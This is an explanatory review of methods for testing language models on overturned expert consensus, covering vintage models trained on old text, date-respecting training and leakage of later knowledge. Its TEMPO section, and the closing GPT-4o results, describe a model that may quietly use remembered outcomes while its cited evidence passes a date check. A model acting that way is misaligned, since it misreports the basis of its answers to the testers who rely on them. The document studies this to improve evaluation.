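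Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, compared the advice in 83 books and pamphlets with a cumulative meta-analysis of 40 studies. They dated the first significant evidence of harm to 1970, by which time two studies had compared infants who died with living ones. In the two studies combined, the odds of SIDS were 2.93 times as high for infants who slept on their front as for those who slept on their back (confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47).

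They also estimated how many babies died because of the advice. If the death rate in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991 had been as low as it was in the year after the government began its campaign against front sleeping, about 11,000 fewer babies would have died. For the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia, they estimated at least 50,000 excess deaths. They call the first calculation crude. Even a prompt warning in 1970 would have taken time to change what parents did.

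The 1970 date depends on information that readers in 1970 did not have. One of the two studies came out in 1965, but its author did not publish the results for each sleeping position until 1972, as a bar chart, and later gave Gilbert and colleagues the figures. A model trained on everything in print by the end of 1970 could not have repeated their calculation. Gilbert and colleagues also used the variation among all the studies, including those from decades later, to set the width of the 1970 interval. That probably widened it, so here the later knowledge may have counted against their conclusion.

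The choice of comparison matters even more. When Gilbert and colleagues compared front sleeping with all other positions, rather than with back sleeping alone, the result did not become significant until 1986. They had a good reason to separate back sleeping from side sleeping, since side sleeping might carry its own risk, but an analyst in 1970 could easily have grouped the two.

The early studies had weaknesses too. In the 1965 study, coroners recorded the position in which they found the dead infants, while health visitors recorded the usual position of the living ones. The 1970 study expressed doubt about its own result because it was significant for the infants' usual position but not for the position in which they were found.

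Even without this later help, a reader could have seen by 1972 that the advice to put infants to sleep on their fronts rested on untested theory, and that the few direct comparisons pointed towards harm. That would have justified a milder warning that flagged the advice and asked for more studies. Researchers published no further comparisons until 1986, although several had collected data in the meantime, so a model with a 1985 cutoff would have had little more to go on than one with a 1972 cutoff.

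The advice may also have made its own harm harder to detect. In studies published while the old advice was in force, the odds of SIDS were about three times as high for front sleepers as for back sleepers. In later studies they were about seven times as high. Gilbert and colleagues think that families already at low risk were more likely to follow official advice, whatever it was. This would have made front sleeping look safer than it was while experts recommended it. A model that relies on the earlier studies without accounting for this could also underestimate the harm.

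### Programs that weighed or searched old literature

Pooling helps only after someone has thought of the question. Computer scientists and philosophers have also built programs to weigh rival theories or to find connections that nobody had looked for.

ECHO, the program that Thagard ran on the ulcer case and discusses in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, belongs to the first group. Each claim in its network has an activation between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). For each claim *j*, the program repeatedly computes

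net*ⱼ* = Σ*ᵢ* *wᵢⱼaᵢ*

where *aᵢ* is the activation of another claim and *wᵢⱼ* is the strength of the link between them, positive for explanation and negative for conflict. A positive total pushes the claim towards acceptance and a negative one towards rejection, until the values settle.

Thagard's program ECHO was not trained on later books, and it applied the same principles in every case. But Thagard chose which claims to enter and specified which ones explained others, and he knew which theory had won. For the eighteenth-century dispute over burning, he coded Lavoisier's argument for oxygen against the older theory of phlogiston. A defender of phlogiston might have entered different facts. ECHO's results show that the historical choices can be reconstructed as coherent, but they are weak evidence that the program would have favored the winning theory at the time.

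In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, used published papers to make a prediction whose outcome he did not know. One set of papers linked fish oil to thinner blood, and another linked thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers lose circulation in the cold. The two sets hardly cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, and a small trial in 1989 found a benefit for some patients. His approach became the model for literature-based discovery, in which a program proposes a link between A and C if some papers connect A with B and others connect B with C.

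Researchers then tested such programs by checking whether they could rediscover Swanson's link from papers published before 1986. This excluded later papers, but the designers knew the target and could adjust a program until it succeeded. In a better test, called time slicing, the tester picks a cutoff date, runs the program on earlier papers across many topics, and counts how many of its proposed links first appear in later papers. A modern medical vocabulary can still carry later knowledge into the program, and the scoring may count a link as correct when later authors mention it only to report that it failed.

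Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues ran a similar test in materials science in 2019. They trained word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Their full collection held about 3.3 million abstracts, and the review *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the team added no labels or explicit rules of chemistry. They then ranked materials by how similar each material's list was to the list for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity.

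For the dated test, they trained separate models on abstracts up to successive cutoff years and checked the top 50 predictions from each. On average, these materials were eight times as likely to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years as randomly chosen materials not yet studied for that use. One compound, CuGaTe₂, reached the top five about four years before researchers reported in 2012 that it was a good thermoelectric.

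The models had no later abstracts, so this work is the closest forerunner of a test with vintage language models. But the researchers chose the property to predict knowing that thermoelectrics had remained an active field. The method also covered only materials already named in the abstracts, a restriction that *Predicting the future applications of any stoichiometric inorganic material* (2024) set out to remove. The eightfold figure measures which materials scientists went on to study, so a compound that attracted many papers but never worked would still have counted as a success.

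## How can a model be kept from knowing the outcome?

Vintage models are the surest way to keep the outcome hidden. But a model that can follow a medical argument needs far more text and computing power than Tshitoyan's date-limited models of the materials literature did, so researchers have also looked for easier methods. They can ask a model about events that happened after its training data ends, or try to make a modern model ignore what it learned about the outcome.

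### Training from scratch on old text

Talkie, released in April 2026, was the largest vintage model that Levine and colleagues knew of. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The cutoff is based on copyright: works published through 1930 are in the public domain in the United States.

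That is little text by modern standards. Evans estimated that a leading model might need 50 trillion words, roughly 200 times as much, and cost more than $200 million to train. He suggested having a language model paraphrase the old material to produce more training text. A modern model might add later facts to the paraphrases, so he proposed first training a weak vintage model and using its paraphrases to train a stronger one.

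Much of the old text is also garbled, because software had to transcribe every page from a physical copy and the usual transcription programs make many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, models trained on machine-transcribed text reached only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. A simple automatic clean-up raised this to about 70 percent. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but the team found that it tends to insert modern facts, so they are building their own transcription system.

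To measure how much ability Talkie loses by training on old text, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing, but on text from the web. Talkie did worse than its twin on average. On tests of knowledge, removing the questions that were anachronistic for 1930 closed about half the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks. Levine and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from a different mix of subjects and from bad transcription, which can be improved.

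Vintage models can also learn a little about things newer than the text they were trained on. When given a few example programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, they wrote some correct programs, all of which were either single lines or small changes to the examples.

After this first stage of training, a model only continues text. It needs further training, called fine-tuning, before it will reliably answer questions, but ordinary fine-tuning data would teach it modern facts and manners. Levine and colleagues therefore took their first question-and-answer pairs from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. To make talkie better at following instructions, they then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge its answers, and trained it towards the answers Claude preferred. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of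 5. A last round used conversations between talkie and another modern model.

They acknowledge that this makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After the process, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters spoke in listicles. The process also poses a risk for tests of expert error, because a judge that knows which theories survived might prefer answers that lean towards them.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried harder to keep modern language out of fine-tuning. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, for about 2.6 passes over 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. In fine-tuning, they accepted an answer only if its words came from an old source passage or a short list of function words such as "the". Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them for knowledge from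 after 1913. Luo and colleagues then trained TypewriterLM to write questions itself, which produced another 287,860 question-answer pairs.

Neither model is good at science. Luo and colleagues tested several models on ARC-Challenge, hard school science questions where guessing gets about 25 percent right. TypewriterLM got 27.9 percent right and talkie 35.6 percent, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model smaller than either, got 51.6 percent. Some of the questions assume later science, so the comparison slightly disadvantages the vintage models. But a model that barely beats guessing on school science is unlikely to find the flaw in a clinical study. TypewriterLM's training text may be part of the problem, since nearly 98 percent of it comes from books in Harvard's library and only 0.13 percent from its one collection of scientific papers.

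Other projects have trained smaller models with different cutoff dates. Ranke-4B, a family of models built by economic historians, was trained on 80 billion tokens and has cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters and scored 23.9 percent on the same science questions, no better than guessing. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) puts the cost of training GPT-1914, which has 774 million parameters, at $1,440.

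A cutoff also depends on knowing when each text was written. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a 983-million-parameter model of classical Chinese trained on 12,262 books. The open collections of such books carry no publication dates, so Liu first dated many of them by the first dynasty named in their opening lines. That rule assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Liu then had a modern language model classify 9,643 books using their title, category, length and opening lines, which removed most but not all of the late material.

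Levine and colleagues hoped to release a larger version of talkie, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), in the summer of 2026. It had probably not appeared by September, when *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used the 13-billion-parameter version and described it as one of the largest models of its kind. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same version alongside models up to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Levine and colleagues also estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

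Testers can use the existing models only for errors that experts still believed at the models' cutoffs. They could ask a model with a cutoff around 1900 about beri-beri, which many early twentieth-century writers blamed on a fungus and doctors now trace to a lack of vitamin B1. They could ask Talkie whether continents move, which most geologists denied in 1930 and accepted in the 1960s.

### Series of models with successive cutoffs

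A series of vintage models with different cutoff dates can show when an answer changes, while a single model gives an answer for only one date. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduces two such series, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, each with a model for every year from 1999 to 2024. ChronoBERT turns text into numbers that another program can use, while ChronoGPT predicts the next word, as a chatbot does.

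Songrun He and colleagues trained the first ChronoGPT on only 7 billion tokens of text from before 2000, repeating the text about ten times. They kept the corpus small partly because they wanted high-quality, openly available text with reliable dates. They then continued training on 65 billion tokens from 2000 to 2024, saving models along the way. Each model has 1.5 billion parameters.

Evans had proposed a similar way to save money, which he called chronological training with forking. A developer trains one model on text up to a certain year, such as 2021, and then copies it. The developer gives one copy extra passes over the old text to make the vintage model for 2021, and trains the other on text from 2022 to 2024. This way, the developer pays for the expensive early training only once. Evans expected the resulting models to be slightly worse because the kind of text changes partway through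 training.

The series also helps a tester trace why a model flags an expert consensus. Neighbouring models differ mainly by one year of text, so if only one of them flags the consensus, the tester knows roughly which publications to examine. If the 1984 model were the first to flag the consensus on ulcers, for instance, the tester would have reason to start with Marshall and Warren's paper.

The existing models are weak, however. Even the earliest ChronoBERT matched or beat BERT, a widely used model from 2018, on a standard set of language tasks, and ChronoGPT beat GPT-2, from 2019, at choosing the most likely end of a sentence. But neither result suggests that ChronoGPT could assess a body of medical research. Later series use about 100 billion tokens a year, according to Luo and colleagues, but their largest models still have only 4 billion parameters.

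Weak reading ability mattered little in a stock-picking test by He and colleagues. They used each model to turn financial news into numbers, fitted a regression to predict the next day's stock returns from those numbers, and chose stocks based on the forecasts. ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT did about as well as the much larger Llama 3.1, which was trained on later text. The regression can make up for a model's weaknesses because it is fitted to years of daily news and prices. Far too few expert consensuses have been overturned to fit anything similar.

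Researchers could use the yearly series to test forecasts of the 2006 trial of low-fat diets. Comparing the forecasts of the 1999 and 2005 models would show whether the studies published in between changed the forecast. The series can't be used for the ulcer case, because even its earliest model may have learned from text that describes the bacterium as the established cause.

### Questions about events after the model's cutoff

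A language model's training data contains nothing about events after its cutoff. A tester can therefore ask the most capable model available about later events, with no special training and no loss of ability. If the cutoff date is right, this excludes knowledge of the outcome as well as using a vintage model does. Developers' stated cutoffs are often vague, however, so the tester should choose events from at least a few months after the stated date.

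Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, used such questions to check their main experiments. They tested two Qwen models, with cutoffs around March 2025 and February 2026, on stock returns, athletes' salaries and court cases that nobody could have known about until after February 2026. This left a margin of about eleven months for the first model but almost none for the second. Between 0 and 0.7 percent of the claims in the models' answers counted as later knowledge.

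This method is slow. About ten years passed between Marshall and Warren's 1984 paper and the American panel that recommended antibiotics. A tester can ask a model trained in 2026 which current consensuses are doubtful, but may have to wait until the late 2030s to grade many of the answers. Using an older model shortens the wait. GPT-2 XL, for example, has no training data from after 2019, so a tester could ask it about any consensus overturned since then, but it is also less capable than newer models.

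### Telling a modern model to ignore what it knows

The easiest method is to tell the model to answer as if it were 1913. Underwood and colleagues tried this in 2025 by asking GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They then had another model estimate the date of each continuation from its style. The estimates clustered in the twenty-first century, and giving GPT-4o 20 examples of period prose instead of one did not help. Continuations by GPT-1914, a far smaller model, were dated close to the genuine books.

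In the same work, expert readers judged only 64 percent of GPT-4o's answers plausible for a writer of 1914. Depending on the model, up to a fifth of the answers included disclaimers that some fact was not yet known in 1914, and so revealed knowledge that the instruction was meant to hide.

Fine-tuning a smaller version of GPT-4o on about 200 period passages cost $29.50 and raised the share of plausible answers to 80 percent. Readers asked to pick out a genuine period passage shown beside three models' answers still chose correctly 56 percent of the time, and they chose the fine-tuned model's answer 30 percent of the time.

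Newer models imitate old prose much better. In the 2026 benchmark, a program that dates texts by their style usually placed GPT-6 Astra's writing within about four years of the target date. But a model that writes in an old style may still know what happened later, just as a modern historian can write like a doctor of 1913 and still know what causes beri-beri.

Telling a model to ignore a fact is least reliable when the fact is causally connected to the question, as Yakura and colleagues point out. Suppose a tester tells a modern model to disregard *Helicobacter pylori* and then asks about the stress theory of ulcers. The model may avoid naming the bacterium, but it has still learned that doctors prescribe antibiotics for ulcers, that operations on the vagus nerve became rare, and that recent textbooks give stress a small role. These facts all follow from the discovery, and each makes the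 stress theory less likely to be right. The model would have to disregard every consequence of the discovery, and nobody can write out a complete list of them. The instruction itself may also be a clue, since a tester has little reason to mention later knowledge unless something changed.

Unlearning, which means training a finished model further so that it can no longer produce selected facts, has a similar problem. Zhang and Stadie object that a model can reconstruct an erased fact from related facts that remain. For example, a model that can still name the drugs that cure ulcers can work out that bacteria are involved. They also object that no fixed list of facts suits every question, because the 1984 ulcer paper is proper evidence for a question set in 1990 but later knowledge for one set in 1980. This second problem is easier to avoid, since a tester who cares only about 1980 could make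 the model unlearn everything later.

Evans suggested a less strict version, in which developers label every training document with its date, including recent ones, and later ask the model to answer as of a particular year. He did not consider this a true vintage model, because knowledge from later documents could still affect the answer.

### Training a model to respect a date

Zhang and Stadie argue that a model can keep its later knowledge as long as it learns not to use it. In their method, TEMPO, the model answers each question several times. Every answer has to list its evidence with dates, and a checking program counts the claims that come from after the cutoff. If any answer in the group contains such a claim, all the answers in the group earn a reward based only on the number of leaked claims, *n*:

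reward = *e*^(−0.5*n*)

An answer with no leaked claims earns 1, an answer with one earns 0.61, and an answer with two earns 0.37. The model earns a reward for accuracy only when no answer in the group contains a leak. If each answer has a 10 percent chance of containing one, a group of eight is free of leaks only 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸). Accuracy therefore adds little to the reward until the model stops citing later facts.

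The researchers tested it on three tasks set in the past: ranking five companies by stock return at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, predicting basketball players' salaries, and predicting the outcome of American court cases. In the results below for the older of the two Qwen models, each cell gives the share of claims that leaked, then a score between 0 and 1.

| | Stock ranking | Salaries | Court cases |
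|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date | 5.4%, 0.584 | 8.1%, 0.607 | 2.2%, 0.757 |
| TEMPO | 2.5%, 0.625 | 3.7%, 0.658 | 0.7%, 0.804 |
| Instruction, on events after the model's cutoff | 0.7%, 0.476 | 0.6%, 0.454 | 0.0%, 0.707 |

TEMPO reduced the newer model's leaks from 2.1–12.7 percent to 0.6–2.4 percent. The model's scores rose on salaries and court cases but fell from 0.690 to 0.630 on stocks. Another method, which checks a finished answer and makes the model redo the leaked parts, had lower leak rates than TEMPO in five of the six comparisons. It scored lower than TEMPO on stocks and on the older model's salary predictions, and higher on the rest. Letting the model search for documents from before the cutoff often increased leaks, because later material got past the date filter.

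Zhang and Stadie interpret TEMPO's scores as genuine prediction because they are higher than the scores on events the models could not have known about. The stock results give reason to doubt this. Without TEMPO, the older model scored 0.476 on unknown events, which is effectively no skill, since 0.5 on that task means the predicted and actual rankings are unrelated. With TEMPO, it scored 0.625 on the early months of the pandemic, which it could have learned about in training. Those months may have been easier to predict, or TEMPO may have taught the model to reason better. But the model may also have kept using its memory without citing it.

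The design of the reward makes the model more likely to use a remembered outcome without stating it. The checking program examines only the claims that the model writes down, while the accuracy reward favours answers that match outcomes the model may remember. Zhang and Stadie prove that, under certain conditions, training reduces the number of leaked claims, but this does not rule out the influence of a remembered outcome that the model leaves unstated.

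With a cutoff of 1980, a model trained in this way might, when asked about ulcers, cite only two reports of bacteria, Freedberg and Barron's from 1940 and Steer and Colin-Jones's from 1975, and conclude that the acid theory was in doubt. Its answer would pass a check of the dates. Yet the model might have picked those two obscure reports out of thousands of papers because its training data showed that they turned out to matter.

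### Which method could test the ulcer case?

| Method | Example | Reversals it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on public-domain text | talkie, 13 billion parameters | Mostly those after 1930 | Poor reader of science |
| Yearly series | ChronoGPT, 1.5 billion parameters | Those since 1999 | Even smaller models |
| Events after a model's cutoff | Any current model | Those still to come | Years of waiting |
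| Instructions, unlearning or TEMPO | Any modern model that allows the method | Any date | The model may still use the outcome |

The ulcer test needs a model that can read medical papers critically and whose training data ends around 1980. None of the models described here meets both requirements. The well-documented vintage models that Liu lists have cutoffs between 1875 and 1946. Luo and colleagues mention a series trained on newspapers with cutoffs up to 1963, but each of those models has only 110 million parameters. The yearly series begin in 1999. The ulcer case, the 1977 advice on fat, the early streptokinase trials and most of the evidence on infant sleep all fall between the cutoffs of the older models and the start of the yearly series.

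The gap is probably due more to copyright than to a shortage of writing. Evans notes that most of the best material from 1950 or 1990, such as scientific papers, still exists, and that the missing text is mostly casual writing of the kind now found on social media. A developer with access to medical journal archives could continue training a model like talkie on text up to 1980, saving a copy of the model for each year.

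Such a model would still have to understand text well, and the 2026 benchmark suggests that vintage models are far from doing so. Underwood and colleagues asked models 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930, the period that talkie's training text covers best. When models wrote their own answers, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1 out of 100 on knowledge and inference, while the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6.

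Part of that difference comes from talkie's trouble in following instructions. Another way to score the benchmark is to check whether a model gives the period answer a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic ones. On this measure, the original talkie, before fine-tuning, did best of all the models tested. It got 44.0 percent correct on knowledge and inference, compared with 38.0 percent for a modern model with 72 billion parameters. Fine-tuning for conversation cut talkie's result to 25.1 percent. A tester might therefore learn more from the probabilities the original model gives to rival statements about ulcers than from asking the conversational version for its opinion, though the original model would still be imitating the writers of its time.

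Until someone builds a model for 1980, a tester could give talkie the ulcer papers published up to that year and ask for a judgment. Its training data contains nothing about the later discovery, except any modern text that got past the filters. But talkie would also know nothing of the randomised trial as doctors have used it since the 1940s, so it would have to learn the methods as well as the findings from the papers. It would also have to keep track of a large literature, and it is less able than modern models to stay coherent in long conversations, which is partly why Yakura and colleagues built their experiment around short, fixed tasks.

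If talkie failed to find a weakness in the ulcer research, a tester could give its modern twin the same kind of task about an invented disease, so that the twin had no outcome to remember. If the twin also missed an obvious weakness in the papers, a model of talkie's size probably cannot do the task, and talkie's failure would reveal nothing about the evidence of 1980.

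## How does later knowledge leak in, and can it be detected?

Talkie's training text was supposed to end in 1930, but when Levine and colleagues asked it who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who first won the office in 1932, and listed three of his New Deal laws. It dated two of them to 1935 instead of 1933, so it had absorbed the later history only partly. The 13-billion-parameter version also contains some information about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany.

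Partial knowledge like this can spoil a test of expert error. If a model's training text included a few later sentences about treating ulcers with antibiotics, the model might doubt the acid theory because of them, and the tester would mistake that doubt for good judgment.

### Later facts in old text

Levine and colleagues name two ways that later facts get into a historical collection. Some modern documents carry the wrong date, and some old documents contain later additions, such as an editor's introduction or footnotes. Additions are especially risky in a test of expert error. For example, a 1990 reprint of a 1920 medical textbook may be catalogued under 1920 and open with a preface about which of its theories turned out to be wrong. The team filtered talkie's text with a program that looked for telltale sequences of words, but the program assessed each document as a whole, so a short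 modern preface to a long old book could easily get through.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to the way libraries date their holdings. Libraries date a book by its year of printing, but they may date a volume of a journal or other series by the year the series began. A volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, which began in 1882, probably got into the pre-1913 collection this way and taught the model that Czechoslovakia was founded in 1918. An earlier version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

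The same mistake would do far more damage in a medical collection for 1980, because most medical research appears in long-running journals. *The Lancet* began in 1823, so Marshall and Warren's 1984 paper on ulcers could be dated 1823 and included.

Newer AI systems can add modern facts when they transcribe old pages, as Levine and colleagues found. In a blurred 1975 paper on stomach bacteria, for example, such a system might replace *Pseudomonas* with *Helicobacter*, a name that dates from 1989. Checking publication dates would not catch the error, because the paper's date is correct.

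Fine-tuning can bring in later knowledge even if the original text is clean, for example when a modern model grades a vintage model's answers. Luo and colleagues argue that removing modern facts from the fine-tuning data is not enough, because modern vocabulary and phrasing remain, so they restricted TypewriterLM's answers to words from old sources. Word choice could matter a good deal in a medical test, because a model that has learned to call stress a "risk factor" for ulcers instead of a "cause" has already moved some way towards the modern view.

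### Cutoff dates that are wrong

The knowledge cutoff a developer states for a model can be too late or too early. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes how Cheng, Marone and colleagues tested these dates in *Dated Data* (2024). They collected successive versions of the same documents and measured how well a model predicted the text of each version. The point where the predictions start to get worse suggests when the model's knowledge of that subject ends.

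This point was often much earlier than the stated cutoff. A recent copy of the web still contains many old pages, and programs that delete near-duplicates may keep an old version and drop a newer one. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) gives a later example. Google's Nano Banana treated December 2024 as the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025.

The test can be unfair if the model's knowledge ends too early, although this does not leak the outcome. A model with a stated cutoff of 1984 might have learned little from that year's journals, where the main ulcer results appeared. If it failed to question the acid theory, the tester might wrongly blame its reasoning.

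The greater threat is a model that knows about events after its stated cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It replied that there was no record of a meeting, but when they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that the model could have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October.

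Besides leaving a margin of a few months, they suggest using only events that happened after the model's release. Even then, later knowledge can leak in if the developer adds information after that date. Developers often attach standing instructions to every conversation, and those for one Claude model with a November 2024 cutoff reportedly mentioned the January 2025 presidential inauguration. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* warns that small updates to a released model could also introduce later knowledge, although the company has never seen this happen in its own tests.

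### Web searches limited by date

A model that can look things up may find the outcome even if its training text doesn't contain it. Search engines let users ask for pages from before a given date, and many forecasting studies have relied on this filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For each of 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, they searched for pages from before the question opened and had an AI model grade about 100 of them for later information.

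On Google, 71 percent of the questions had at least one page with major later information, and 41 percent had at least one that gave away the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81 and 55 percent. These numbers may be somewhat too high, because with 100 pages per question, a few grading errors can produce a false leak. The grader matched human judgments exactly on 76 percent of a sample.

The individual cases are harder to dispute. One question, opened in 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Other pages contained later updates or gave false dates. An omission can also leak the answer. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 listed no war, which answered a question about whether one would occur by 2024.

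To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues used 93 yes-or-no questions from after a model's cutoff, each with at least one page that gave away the answer. They scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with pages free of later information, about the same as with no pages. It scored 0.108 with pages that contained major later information or the answer, and 0.129 with only the pages that gave away the answer.

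The order of search results can also leak the outcome, even if every page is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with Covid-19. A medical search engine would probably do something similar with papers from before 1981. It might rank Freedberg and Barron's 1940 report of stomach bacteria near the top because later ulcer researchers cited it, although a reader in 1980 would have had trouble finding it. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages by simple word matching or with an older search system, though both would find fewer useful pages.

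The safest remedy is to save the pages at the time, as FutureSearch does. Its first set of about 150 forecasting questions required roughly 1.5 million web addresses, and its second, of 1,500 questions, required about 15 million. El Lahib and colleagues point out that the company's published system still used live Google results to rank the saved pages, so hindsight could affect the order. For a test set in 1980, printed journals can serve as the archive, because their text can't be changed after printing. The tester would still need a way to search them without favouring the papers that later became famous.

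Other researchers use the live web but filter what the forecaster sees. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a language model that blocks later or answer-revealing content before it reaches the forecaster. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which audited 2,272 search results, notes that a future date on a page may refer to something that has happened or only to something already scheduled. A filter has to tell these cases apart. Blocking an updated page also removes its earlier version. Paleka and colleagues warn that if the earlier version would have misled the forecaster, the filter makes the forecaster look better than it is.

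### What the tester gives away

The tester can reveal the outcome without giving the model any later documents. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the tester is grading its answer in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no. The researchers found this kind of flaw in at least 4 percent of the questions in one published forecasting set and at least 10 percent in another.

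The choice of cases can reveal just as much about the outcome. The best-known stories of expert error, such as Marshall's, are famous because the dissenter won, so a model can do well on a test built from them by always siding with the dissenter. Paleka and colleagues found a similar problem in questions that researchers had written from news reports after the events. In one set, the questions contained so many clues that even weak classifiers got over 80 percent of the yes-or-no answers right. One question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

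Dissenters who lost are harder to find because few people write about them later. A tester could look for them in the journals of the time. For example, the tester could collect every letter in a 1980 volume of *The Lancet* that disputes an accepted view, and only then check which writers were right.

Archives can have the same bias. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) imagine a model trained on old financial news about companies that still exist. The collection leaves out small companies that did badly and closed, so the model will overrate small companies, even though every article is from before the cutoff. A medical collection would have a similar bias if librarians had chosen which papers to scan based on what later readers asked for. Radomski and colleagues found that bacteria appeared in 4 of 162 ulcer papers from 1943 to 1953. If bacteria appeared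 in a tenth of the ulcer papers from those years in a model's training data, the tester should suspect that hindsight had shaped the collection.

### One ulcer question and fifty medical claims

Suppose a tester asks a vintage model with a 1980 cutoff, "Could bacteria cause ulcers?" The question names the right rival theory, and Bayes' rule shows how much that alone could give away:

odds after the question = odds before × P(question | bacteria are the cause) / P(question | they are not)

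In a made-up example, a model starts with a 5 percent probability that bacteria cause most ulcers, which is odds of 1 to 19. If a tester is 20 times as likely to ask about bacteria when they are the cause as when they are not, the question alone raises the odds to 20 to 19, or about 51 percent. A real model may respond less strongly. The tester can check for this effect by asking the same question about viruses, moulds and tight clothing. If the model's probability is unusually high for every cause the tester names, the wording is raising it.

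A neutral version would give the model fifty claims from 1980 medical textbooks and ask for the probability that each one is wrong or leaves out a major cause. One claim would be that excess acid is the main cause of ulcers, and the request would not mention bacteria. The tester should pick the other 49 by a fixed rule, such as the first claim about a cause on every twentieth page, and keep the original wording of all fifty.

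This makes the answers much easier to interpret. If the model ranks the acid claim as the third most doubtful of the fifty, it would rank that high by chance only 6 percent of the time. If the model gives every claim a 30 percent chance of being wrong, its doubt about the acid claim means little. If it doubts the acid claim only when the tester mentions bacteria, the doubt came from the tester's hint. The neutral version is harder for the model, and a weak one may give each claim too little attention. Asking about each claim in a separate conversation would help.

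### Asking for what nobody could have known

A leak is easiest to prove when a model gives an answer that no amount of skill could have produced at the time. Sarkar and Vafa define lookahead bias in these terms. They split an outcome *Y* into two parts,

*Y* = *μ* + *ε*

where *μ* is the best possible forecast from the information available and *ε* is the part that nobody could have predicted. An honest forecast can't be correlated with *ε*. If a model's forecasts are, the model has used later information.

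The first test used 1,000 earnings calls, in which company executives discuss results with investors, from September to November 2019. Llama 2, a model trained on later text, was given the opening of each call and asked to predict the company's risks for 2020 using only information from before the call. It mentioned "COVID-19", a term that did not exist at the time of the calls, in 6.8 percent of its answers. Without the instruction to ignore later information, it mentioned the term in 12.2 percent.

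A subtler sign of a leak was that "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0 percent of the answers about 2020, but in only 2.2 percent when Sarkar and Vafa repeated the exercise with calls from 2018 and risks for 2019. An analyst could have raised either risk in 2019, so no single answer proves a leak, and only the difference between the years reveals it.

Their second test used 732 elections to the US House of Representatives. Llama 2 read short biographies of the two leading candidates from the website Ballotpedia and picked the likelier winner. Even in races decided by 0.5 to 2 percentage points, which political scientists often treat as coin tosses, it was right 70 to 80 percent of the time. That is strong evidence of leakage, unless the biographies contained hints about who won.

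A tester could look for similar signs of leakage in a model whose training text is meant to end in 1980. Nothing in the medical literature of the time suggested that someone in Perth would explain ulcers. If the model associates ulcer research with Perth more than with other cities of its size, its training data probably includes later text.

These tests can reveal a leak but can't rule one out, as Sarkar and Vafa stress. Lopez-Lira and colleagues explain that whatever a tester gets a model to recall is the minimum it remembers, because a different prompt might draw out more. GPT-4o's two answers about Biden and Xi may be an example.

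Their own results show that a model's apparent compliance can be misleading. They told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5 percent. It was right 97.6 percent of the time for quarters before this pretend cutoff and 98.0 percent for those after it, compared with 40 percent for quarters after its real cutoff. Even a lower score after 2010 would not have shown that the model was ignoring what it knew, since it might only have been imitating a worse forecaster.

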